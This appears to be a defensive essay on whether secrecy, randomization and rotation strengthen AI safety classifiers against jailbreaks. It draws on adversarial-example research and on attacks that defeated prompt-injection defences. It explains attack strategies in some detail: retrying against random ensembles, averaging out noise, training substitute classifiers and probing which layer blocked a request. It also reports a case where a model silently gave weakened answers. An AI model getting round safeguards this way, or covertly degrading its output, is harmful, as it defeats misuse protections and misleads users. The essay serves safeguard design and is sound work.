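# Secrecy, randomization and rotation in the design of AI safeguards

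## What secrecy, randomization and rotation change in a safeguard stack

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from so much text that they can explain some dangerous things, such as how to make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Developers train their models to refuse such requests and add further protections around the model. Together these protections make up the safeguard stack. A central part of it is the classifier, a separate model that decides whether to flag a request or an answer as harmful. People try to get past the safeguards with a jailbreak, which rewords a request or adds something to it. A universal jailbreak works for many requests, so finding one can be enough to get harmful answers on a whole subject.

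Developers can make jailbreaks harder to find by building better classifiers. They can also make the defence harder to study by hiding which classifiers run (secrecy), choosing among several at random (randomization) or changing them over time (rotation). Whether this helps depends on what an attacker can learn from the stack, which is easiest to see by following one request through it.

### One request through the stack

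Suppose a user asks for help with a laboratory procedure that has both medical and military uses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which an input classifier reads the request first. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, then had a language model generate examples of both and trained the classifiers on them.

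What the user sees after a block depends on the product. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, app users get a notice that a less capable model has taken over, and the answer carries that model's name. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The checks also cover files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Programmers who call the model from their own software get a response labeled "refusal", usually with a policy area such as "bio" or "cyber", as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes. If the block comes before the model has written anything, the response is empty.

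If the request passes, it reaches the model, which may still decline because of its training. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers, lists this kind of refusal as ordinary text, without the label that marks a classifier's decision.

If the model does answer, an output classifier checks the answer as it is generated. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to estimate, at each token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Once the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer, and the user sees it break off partway. The surrounding software has to carry out that decision correctly. During one test, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

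Anthropic has since changed this layout. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some answers look harmless unless they are read next to the request. They therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. To save money, they put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one, and in an early version about 10% of traffic went on to the expensive stage. In their final system, the cheap stage is a linear probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity, which the system has to compute anyway.

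Account checks cover more than a single exchange. OpenAI may delay answers to a user flagged by its monitoring while it runs additional checks, and if the checks fail, the user gets no text. For suspicious cybersecurity requests, OpenAI can return an error, sometimes in the middle of an answer, and can temporarily revoke access. If a customer's software identifies each end user, OpenAI can revoke one user's access after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organization may lose access. Users can report a mistaken block, but OpenAI says a report does not immediately lift an account-level check.

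A jailbreak has to get past every layer that applies to it. In *SoK*, a survey of protections against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if the classifier allows the exchange and the model still produces harmful content. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. But blocks at different layers look different from outside. An attacker whose answer breaks off halfway knows that the request got past the input check, and can concentrate on the output.

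### Terms for attackers and errors

An adaptive attacker changes their methods in response to the particular defence. For example, a spammer might notice that a filter catches a certain phrase and stop using it.

An attacker with white-box access knows the defence's inner workings, like a researcher who downloads a published classifier and inspects its parameters. An attacker with black-box access sees only the defence's responses, like a customer who can send messages and observe which ones the system blocks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses similar definitions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and calls everything in between "gray-box". NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box because the attacker knows which protections are in place. A broader sense of "adaptive" is more useful here, because an attacker can also learn a lot about a defence from its responses.

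An attack transfers when it is developed against one classifier and also succeeds against another. For example, a spammer might rewrite a message until it passes one company's filter, and the same message might then pass a second company's filter on the first try.

A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags, such as a pharmacist's question about a toxic dose. The need to limit false positives constrains the rest of the design, since a system could stop all jailbreaks by blocking every request. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) notes that a safeguard can do well in adversarial tests and still be unusable because it refuses too much harmless traffic. Sharma and colleagues measured a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points on real traffic, or 3,800 per million requests, and Cunningham and colleagues later got their system down to flagging 0.05%,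 or 500 per million. Some of those requests will have been harmful, so these figures are upper bounds on the number of false positives. Any comparison between two defences should hold the false positive rate fixed, because otherwise the stricter one will do better by refusing more harmless requests.

### What each tactic denies the attacker

Secrecy keeps attackers from learning about the defence. A developer can separately hide that a classifier exists, how it works, and whether it acted on a given request. Sharma and colleagues say in a footnote to their paper that they left out some details of how their system works to keep it secure.

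Anthropic tried hiding the safeguard's action itself when it released Fable 5. The system card, a long safety document, stated that the model would give weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI models, and that users would not see this happen. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the backlash began within hours of the release, and that by the next day the company had decided to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making a safeguard robust takes time, whereas Anthropic could target a hidden one narrowly and ship it quickly with few false positives. By this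 account, Anthropic used secrecy because the safeguard was not yet robust. This harmed honest users, who could not tell a deliberately weak answer from the model's best effort.

Randomization keeps an attacker from being certain how the system will respond to the next message. It usually takes the form of a randomized ensemble, a group of classifiers from which the system picks one at random to judge each input. Even an attacker who knows every classifier in the group may not know which one will judge the next message. A single attempt, whether it passes or is blocked, therefore doesn't show how reliably a jailbreak works.

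Rotation gives an attacker less time to use what they have learned, because the system switches among existing classifiers on a schedule. It differs from replacement, in which the developer retires a classifier and deploys a newly trained one. A classifier that rotates out, unlike a retired one, will come back with the same weaknesses.

Rotation has a longer history in network security, where it is called moving target defence. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) surveys systems that keep changing features such as network addresses, so that an intruder's map of the network goes out of date. The defender has to choose what to change, how and when. Changes can be made on a schedule, in response to an alert, or both. Changing too slowly gives the intruder time to scan the system and break in, while changing too often uses up resources and interrupts service.

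According to the survey, the thing that moves must have a vast number of possible values, or the attacker can try them all, and shuffling helps little when a component has only one or two versions. This condition is hard for AI safeguards to meet. Network addresses are plentiful, but good safety classifiers are expensive to train and test, so a developer probably has only a handful.

### Why a defender hopes for more than a delay

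Secrecy, randomization and rotation could help most by making attackers face classifiers with different blind spots, since slowing attackers down has fairly little value by itself. An attacker who rewords a request until one classifier lets it through has fitted the wording to that classifier's mistakes. Another classifier, with different training data or a different view of the conversation, makes other mistakes and may catch the same wording. The attacker would then have to start over, which is a much bigger setback than having to wait.

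Some evidence suggests that classifiers can differ in this way. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes, which read the model's internal activity, pick up signals complementary to those of classifiers that read the text, and that combining the two can give stronger protection than either alone. But their system runs both on the same exchange, so the finding supports using varied classifiers and leaves open whether to select among them at random or rotate them.

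However, NIST cites several studies in which different models learned overlapping boundaries between classes, which helps attacks transfer between models. Classifiers that one developer trains on the same constitution and synthetic examples probably overlap more than most. A developer can measure how much a given pair overlaps, and the case for randomization or rotation depends heavily on the result.

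Randomization may also help because a dangerous attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert attempting something like a chemical weapon needs detailed, reliable help with most of the steps, so they asked their testers to get answers to ten harmful questions rather than just one. Suppose a jailbreak always passes classifier A and never passes classifier B, and the system picks one of the two with equal chance for each message. With only one attempt per question, the attacker's chance of getting all ten answers is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand.

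If the attacker can instead resend each question until it goes through, each takes two attempts on average, so all ten take about twenty. Resending removes almost all of the protection, even though neither classifier has changed.

### The doubt: probing, repeating and waiting

Attackers can respond to randomization by resending a request, and to a secret defence by probing it. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can evade a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries, and some need only the final decision, without a score. Attackers can also train a substitute classifier, develop an attack against it, and rely on that attack also working against the real one.

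The figure of 1,000 comes from research on machine-learning classifiers in general, and universal jailbreaks seem to be far harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers, or one per 53,000. They found 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, or one per 113,000, though a rate based on two discoveries is unreliable. No tester found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of work on the final system. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in an earlier two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a developer cannot assume that persistent probing will always fail.

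Against rotation the attacker can wait. A jailbreak that stopped working on Tuesday works again when Tuesday's classifier gives way to Monday's, and an attacker who keeps one jailbreak for each classifier in the cycle hardly needs to wait at all. Machine learning also has a long record of defences that looked strong until someone attacked them adaptively. So the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes one of these tactics, and a designer who is considering them has four questions to answer:

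1. **What can stay hidden?** Honest users need to know that the system blocked them and roughly why, and every such notice informs attackers too. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.
2. **Does a random draw beat running every classifier?** In the example above, a system that ran both A and B would have stopped the jailbreak every time. Running both costs more computation, though, and if each flags a different 0.1% of harmless requests, the pair flags 0.2%, while a random draw stays at 0.1%.
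3. **How many attempts does an attacker get?** The gap between one in a thousand and near certainty came entirely from retries. Anthropic already counts refused requests against a customer's rate limits. It also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, in the categories where it measures few false positives, and says that it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts at circumvention.
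4. **How fast can the developer replace a classifier?** Rotation brings old weaknesses back, and only a new classifier can remove them. Sharma and colleagues designed their method partly for this purpose: the team can revise the constitution, generate fresh examples and train again. The time this takes, including the tests before release, is the time for which a newly found jailbreak keeps working.

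## How adaptive attacks defeated randomized and obfuscated defences

Most of the evidence on how well randomness and secrecy work against adaptive attackers comes from research on image classifiers. An imperceptible change to a photograph can make a classifier mistake a truck for a dog. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example and the size of the change its distortion. They consider a defence successful if attackers can't produce adversarial examples without making changes that people would notice. Four studies between 2017 and 2020 used adaptive attacks to test more than thirty defences, and very few withstood them.

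### Ten detectors and three ensembles

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors, which are meant to spot adversarial examples so that the system can reject them. They considered three attackers: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew its design but not its parameters, and one who knew everything. Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, because earlier tests had used weak attacks. Against the attacker who knew everything, five detectors gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

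Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, the one that held up best used randomness. It ran the network 30 times on each image, switching off a different random set of artificial neurons each time, and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, it caught 95% of the images made by an attacker who did not know about it. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for it. They then built images to work under many random settings at once, and 98% of these got through. On CIFAR-10, this took about five times as much distortion as an attack without the detector, though people still couldn't see it. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken and called randomization the most promising direction for further work.

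The extra difficulty arises because an attacker who can't predict which neurons will be off needs an image that works for nearly every combination. Making one is about as hard as making an image that transfers to a network the attacker has never seen. The randomness therefore took away most of the benefit of white-box access, but it could not do more, because adversarial examples do transfer. Carlini and Wagner thought a randomized defence might succeed if someone found a way to stop transfer.

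They also measured how much an attacker loses by not knowing a detector's parameters. For one detector, they split the training data in half, gave one half to the attacker and trained the real detector on the other. The attacker trained a copy of the detector and built images to fool it. Those images fooled the real detector 98% of the time, with only 4% more distortion than an undefended network required under the same conditions. Hiding the parameters did very little here because the attacker could train a close copy.

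He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each. One combination simplified images in two ways, removing small changes to many pixels and large changes to a few, so each method should catch changes the other missed. They fooled the pair on every test image. On the colour photographs, this took less distortion than fooling the stronger method alone. Another combination ran three unrelated detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. This raised the necessary distortion by about 60%, but the changes remained invisible.

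Transfer seems to explain much of this. He et al. built images against each of the three detectors and tried them on the other two. Images built against the detector that reads the network's inner layers fooled the others 51% and 92% of the time, compared with 21% and 18% for images built against the detector that uses a statistical estimate of what normal photographs look like.

He and colleagues always ran all three detectors, so they did not test random selection, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If a system picked one of the three at random for each image, an attacker who had studied only the inner-layer detector would get through (100 + 51 + 92) / 3 = 81% of the time, and one who had studied only the statistical detector would get through 46% of the time. A designer should assume that the attacker will study whichever detector gives the higher success rate, and should measure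 transfer in both directions for each pair of classifiers.

### What an attacker learns from a gradient

The attacks in these studies relied on gradients. For an image classifier, the gradient lists how much the classifier's error would change if each value in the image increased slightly. An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient all at once, change every value a little in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. Without the gradient, the attacker would have to test changes by trial and error. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values, so testing each one separately would take that many trials for a single step.

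A defence can stop this kind of attack by correcting the classifier's errors. It can also leave the errors in place and make the gradient useless for finding them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that designers often did the second while believing they had done the first. They described three ways in which a defence can obscure its gradient:

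- **Shattered gradients** come from a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. One defence turned the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers' attack left the classifier right on 50% of images. Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient with a smooth stand-in for that step, and accuracy fell to 0%.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness. The gradient differs from one run to the next, so an attacker who calculates it once may move in a direction that only works for that run.
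- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from a very long chain of calculations, along which the numbers shrink towards zero or grow out of control. One defence repeatedly adjusted each image towards what a generative model rated as likely. Its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist attackers with full access, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, which reduces its errors directly. The researchers could not refute the claims made for these two, but the better one classified only 47% of images correctly under attack.

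One of the randomized defences resized each image by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it. Its designers tested it with an attack on a small set of these random choices, and the classifier still got 32.8% of images right. They dismissed an attack on many more choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues knew the range of possible sizes and borders, but not which ones the system would draw. They carried out such an attack by averaging over the possible choices, and accuracy fell to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

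An attacker can overcome randomness in a detector's score by averaging repeated measurements. Suppose that a change to an input lowers the suspicion score by 2 points on average, but that randomness shifts each measurement up or down by 10 points with equal chance. A single measurement then shows either a drop of 12 or a rise of 8, so it gives the right direction only half the time. Over many measurements, the random shifts tend to cancel out and the average settles near a drop of 2. With 100 measurements, the typical error of the average is 10/√100 = 1 point, and the average gives the right direction about 97% of the time. With 400 measurements, the average is almost certain to give the right direction.

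Averaging over random draws also works for gradients, because the gradient of the average score equals the average of the gradients. The attacker can therefore target the defence's average behaviour without knowing any particular draw. An attacker with a copy of the defence can also generate as many draws as necessary on their own computer.

An attacker who averages over a defence's random versions finds only the weaknesses those versions share. If a system picks at random between two classifiers, and a change lowers one score by 10 while raising the other by 10, the average effect is zero and the attacker learns nothing useful. Random resizing does not produce such opposing effects, because the same network classifies every version of the image and makes much the same mistakes on all of them. Choosing randomly among classifiers that were trained very differently might work better.

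### Defences that had already passed adaptive tests

These results led designers to test their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around all of them, although most had already been tested this way. Several of the thirteen used randomness.

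One defence added random noise to an image and flagged the image if the classifier's scores changed too much. Its designers had tried an attack that averaged over the noise, with little success, and reported that the defence caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues found that this attack had the wrong goal. It produced images that the classifier labelled with abnormally high confidence, which the detector picked up. When they aimed for images with ordinary scores and still averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. So a designer can't conclude much from the failure of one averaging attack, because the attack may have had the wrong goal.

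Another defence blended each image with randomly chosen other images before classifying it. The designers' own adaptive attack left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their attack and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network scored without the defence, so nearly all of the apparent benefit had come from a weak test. A speech-recognition defence compared the transcript of a whole recording with the transcript of an opening portion of random length. It raised the distortion needed for a successful attack only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that randomness rarely helps unless the design gives it a principled role.

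Randomness can also create a new weakness. One of the thirteen defences drew random samples while classifying an image, and its answers varied so much that 5% to 10% of its decisions on unaltered images were wrong. An attacker could submit the same image until the system made a mistake. At an error rate of 5%, 20 submissions would produce at least one mistake with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Drawing more samples would have reduced the variation but required more computation for each decision. Lucas and colleagues (2023) later studied the advantage of repeated attempts in more detail.

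The thirteen defences also included ensembles whose members were trained to differ. In one, each network learned a slightly different task so that adversarial examples would not transfer between them. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5%. They reduced the accuracy of another, which rewarded its networks for disagreeing about the less likely answers, from 48.4% to zero. Both systems combined all their members' answers, so neither result directly tests a defence that picks a member at random. However, a later attack defeated a randomized ensemble that Pinot and colleagues had proposed in 2020. Training classifiers to differ doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes under attack, so a developer who wants to rely on their differences would have to test the ensemble with an adaptive attack.

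### Language models: two relevant defences out of twelve

Research on language models has repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text hidden in a file or web page that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, using automated search, attacker models trained by trial and error, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

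Ten of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated relied on neither secrecy nor randomness. Three gave the model extra or repeated instructions, three trained it on examples of attacks, and four placed a filter around it. Their failures show that fixed defences are often weak, which is a reason to look for something better, but they are little evidence of whether hiding or varying a filter would have helped. In Nasr and colleagues' description, none of the twelve picks at random among classifiers or rotates them.

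The defences Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text under inspection. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the system treats the text as having hijacked it. Without needing to learn the key, Nasr and colleagues found text that passed this check and still redirected the main model. The main model then carried out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

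MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a hidden, harmless one. If both runs produce the same action, the action probably comes from planted text, and MELON flags it. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this design and 95% of the time with full information about it.

The comparison gives a rough measure of how much secrecy helps. MELON stopped 24 attacks in 100 when the attacker didn't know its design, and 5 in 100 when the attacker did. Secrecy helped, but a developer who tested only against uninformed attackers would still have seen the defence fail about three times in four. Both defences guard against prompt injection, so the figures may not apply to a classifier that looks for dangerous content.

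### From a downloadable model to a hosted one

Customers of a hosted model have only black-box access, so they can't calculate gradients or generate random draws on their own computers. The developer can also limit their attempts or close their accounts. By contrast, most of the image studies gave the attacker full knowledge and as many attempts as the hardware allowed. Nasr and colleagues also assumed large computing resources, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how many resources that would take.

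The difference in attempts can be huge. To get past one defence with shattered gradients, Tramèr and colleagues averaged 20,000 gradient calculations at each of 100 steps, or two million for a single image. Cunningham and colleagues' testers sent about 921,000 queries in total to the two versions of Anthropic's classifiers compared earlier. An attack that needed two million messages for each harmful question would be expensive and easy to notice.

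Randomness is more useful against attackers who must learn from responses, because each measurement requires them to send a message. In the earlier example, the attacker needed about 100 measurements to judge a change that would have taken one without randomness. If the same held for every step, a search that took 1,000 queries would take 100,000. The number of measurements grows with the square of the random shift, so doubling the shift from 10 to 20 points would require four times as many. The attacker can respond by trying bigger changes, since at the original 10-point shift, a change worth 4 points instead of 2 needs only about 25 measurements.

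Qin, Fan and colleagues found this trade-off on image classifiers in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021). Adding a little random noise to each query weakened several query-based attacks, and the protection depended on the size of the noise relative to the changes the attacker was testing. More noise gives more protection but also causes more mistakes on legitimate inputs, so the false positive rate limits how much noise a defender can add.

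A hosted service can also withhold information that would help an attacker. Nasr and colleagues' automated search received each filter's confidence score as well as its decision. A service that only blocks or allows a request hides that score, so an attacker can't tell whether a blocked attempt came close to passing.

Hiding the parameters may help more on a hosted model than it did in Carlini and Wagner's experiment. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks on images typically succeed less than half the time, and that success depends heavily on how similar the attacker's copy is to the real model. Carlini and Wagner reached 98% success with a copy trained the same way on similar data, though they used more distortion than an attack on the real model required. An outsider who has never seen a developer's training examples would probably build a worse copy.

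Attackers of language models depend less on the information that randomization and obfuscation remove. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and recommended methods that work directly with wording. In their competition for human attackers, participants beat every challenge, even those that gave them limited information about the system. On a selected set of defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants together succeeded every time. A person who guesses why a request failed can try a different approach without averaging the results of thousands of small changes, so random noise in the responses probably slows a person much less than it slows a search algorithm.

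Attackers of language models also have more freedom. An adversarial image has to look almost the same as the original, while a jailbreak can have any length and style as long as the answer is useful. The image studies therefore probably overstate what an outsider can learn about a hosted classifier and understate the number of ways around it. I don't expect these two errors to cancel exactly, so a developer needs to test the actual system.

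### Randomized smoothing

One use of randomness comes with a guarantee. Athalye and colleagues left defences with mathematical proofs out of their sample. The best-known randomized defence with such a proof came a year later, in Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

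The guarantee depends on how clearly that answer wins. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer comes up with probability p above one half, then no change to the image smaller than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 90% becomes about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The size of a change is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, on a scale where turning one black pixel value fully white counts as 1.

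The reason is that the noisy copies of the original image overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered one, so most of the votes must stay the same. In this example, a change of size 0.3 can reduce the winning share from 90% to about 75% at worst. The change would have to reach 0.64 before the share could fall to 50%, where another answer might win.

The proof for smoothing holds even if the attacker knows the network, the amount of noise and the whole procedure. Averaging defeated random resizing because it exposed errors that the randomness had only hidden. With smoothing, the defender does the averaging first and the proof applies to the averaged classifier, so an attacker who averages over the noise arrives at the same classifier. In practice, the system estimates the vote from a limited number of copies, which leaves a small chance of error that the designer can reduce by using more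 copies.

The guarantee covers only small changes and requires a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes of size up to 0.5. The system also has to classify many copies of every input, whereas a randomized ensemble runs only one classifier. For text, a designer would have to measure distance in some other way, such as the number of words changed. A jailbreak can replace every word of a request and keep its meaning, so a limit of that kind would not cover it.

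## Choosing what to keep secret

Kerckhoffs's principle is that only the key to a cipher should have to stay secret. It comes from rules for military ciphers that the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. An army can't keep a cipher's design secret because too many people have to use it, and sooner or later the enemy will capture a machine or a manual. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the rule more bluntly: "the enemy knows the system".

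A key can stay secret because it comes from a vast set of possible keys, it is easy to change, and using it does not reveal it. A hidden classifier meets all three conditions poorly.

### Why a classifier makes a poor key

A 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A computer trying a trillion keys per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. The attacker also has to get the key exactly right, since a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish.

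A developer has far fewer classifiers to choose from, and an attacker doesn't need to match the chosen one exactly. In Carlini and Wagner's experiment with image detectors, attacks built on a copy nearly always fooled the real detector.

A developer can replace a leaked key in moments without changing the rest of the system. To replace a leaked classifier, the developer has to train a new one and check that it doesn't block too many harmless requests.

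A classifier reveals a little information every time it blocks or allows a request, whereas intercepting millions of messages encrypted with a good cipher brings an attacker no closer to knowing the key. One yes-or-no response can at best halve the number of possibilities, so four well-chosen requests could tell 16 candidate classifiers apart, and ten could tell apart about a thousand. A real attacker would need more, because the candidates will agree about most requests and the other layers interfere, but the total is still small compared with the number of messages an ordinary customer can send.

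The closest thing to a cryptographic key in a safeguard stack is the random choice of classifier that the system makes anew for each message. This choice is very easy to change, but with a handful of classifiers it has only a few possible values.

### The case for secrecy as an added cost

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. A developer whose defence meets this standard can still keep the design private, which leaves attackers with more to find out.

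The extra work that secrecy creates for attackers can matter, as MELON showed by performing better against uninformed attackers. Secrecy also makes other protections more effective. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 1,000 messages with inside knowledge and 5,000 without it, and the developer closes a suspicious account after 500 messages. Secrecy then raises the number of accounts the attacker needs from two to ten.

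This benefit may not last, because one attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online for everyone else to use. Secrecy also keeps out people who would have looked for weaknesses in order to report them. I think a developer should therefore treat secrecy as a way to slow attackers down, and decide separately about each thing it could hide, since some secrets harm honest people much more than others.

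### The existence of a safeguard

An attacker who doesn't know about a safeguard has no reason to work around it. If the safeguard weakens answers instead of blocking them, the attacker may not notice that an attempt has failed.

Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had a safeguard for requests about building frontier AI models, but kept secret when it acted. Requests about cybersecurity or biology caused a visible switch to another model, while requests about building frontier models caused no switch, according to the system card passage reproduced in Willison (2026). Even this limited secrecy caused serious problems for honest users.

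If a safeguard deliberately weakens an answer without telling the user, they may rely on it, whereas a visible block lets them rephrase the request, use another tool or complain. An application developer might spend days looking for a bug in their own software. Researchers testing the model would report the safeguard's effect as a limit of the model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a tool that avoids this research error when the switch to another model is visible. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that the tool records which model served each answer, which it couldn't do if the model's developer concealed the switch.

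Hiding a safeguard also deprives the developer of information. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Users can't report blocks they can't see, so mistakes in a hidden safeguard are likely to last longer.

Goldman reported that when Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. By September 2026, however, Anthropic listed it among the safeguards with few false positives. This suggests that the company needed secrecy for a few months at most, but it doesn't show that a visible version would have worked well at launch, because Anthropic had three months to improve the safeguard.

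Some critics objected mainly to the concealment. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and described the hidden safeguard as the damaging part. Others objected to the restriction itself, and making the safeguard visible did not answer their objection. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. According to Fortune (2026), Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have access.

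The episode may also have made people more suspicious of Anthropic's other safeguards. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told his followers that the policy strengthened the argument that safety is a pretext for monopoly. This was a lot of harm for such a narrow safeguard to cause, so developers should generally disclose that a safeguard exists and show users when it acts.

### Identity, weights and training data

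Hiding which classifier a system uses barely affects honest users. A pharmacist whose question is blocked, for example, has no use for the classifier's name. How much it hinders attackers depends on whether the classifier is publicly available. Some developers use guardrails that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma. Yang and colleagues (2025) identified hidden open-source guardrails from the behaviour of the systems that used them. An attacker who learns which guardrail a system uses can download it and get white-box access. If the developer built the classifier privately, knowing its name helps an attacker much less.

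Openly available guardrails may also be weak to begin with. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) tested several safeguard stacks built from downloadable models, and existing attacks got past every purpose-built guardrail tested. Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, performed better when given instructions and a few examples of what to flag. On a set of requests about weapons, the existing attacks never succeeded against the Gemma 2 stack. ShieldGemma, a purpose-built guardrail, was built from the same underlying model, so a specialised guardrail isn't necessarily the stronger choice.

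A developer can also keep the classifier's weights (its numerical parameters) and training data private. This stops attackers from examining the classifier directly and makes it harder for them to build a close copy. McKenzie and colleagues recommend training safeguard models on private data or starting from a model unavailable outside the company. They also advise against releasing closely related models, either as downloads or through a moderation service that lets customers check whether a classifier flags their text.

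Following the last piece of advice would hurt small companies, which rely on free guardrails because they can't afford to build their own, and application developers, who use moderation services to check content before it reaches a model. An AI developer who wants to offer these tools could build the public classifier from a different base model and different data than the private one, then measure how often attacks on the public classifier transfer to the private one.

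Keeping weights private also makes it harder for outside researchers to study adaptive attacks, since most of what is known about them comes from defences that researchers could run on their own computers. I still think the weights are one of the better secrets to keep for a classifier that guards against catastrophic misuse, because blocked users lose little by not having them. Those users need to know the rules, which the developer can publish without releasing the training examples.

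### Which layer blocked the request

An attacker who knows which layer blocked a request can work on the layers one at a time. Suppose a combination lock has three dials, each with 100 positions. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief needs at most 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 tries. If the lock gives no sign until all three are right, the thief may need 100 × 100 × 100, or a million. Similarly, an attacker who can't tell which layer blocked a request has to get past all of them at once to learn anything.

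The advantage shrinks if the thief can practise on a similar lock. If practice narrows each dial to five likely positions, the thief needs at most 15 tries with the clicks and 125 without them, so the clicks save far less work than before. Similarly, an attacker can practise on a stand-in made from openly available models.

McKenzie and colleagues describe an attacker's access using a grid with two dimensions. The first is how far the attacker can separate the layers. At one extreme, the attacker can run each layer alone, for example through a moderation service. In the middle, every request goes through the whole system, but the attacker can tell which layer blocked it. At the other extreme, the attacker sees only the final result. The second dimension is whether the attacker can see inside each layer or only its decisions.

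The grid is useful because developers can change these two things separately. A company might guard its classifier's weights and still send a different error message from each layer. McKenzie and colleagues found that the Claude Opus 4 API revealed which component had blocked a request, and that they could infer this for GPT-5 by comparing responses to successive requests. They also found vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking the components separately.

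Researchers testing their own Gemma 2 safeguard pipeline got harmful answers to 71% of the weapons requests when they could see which layer had blocked an attempt, and to 33% when they developed their attacks on a stand-in pipeline.

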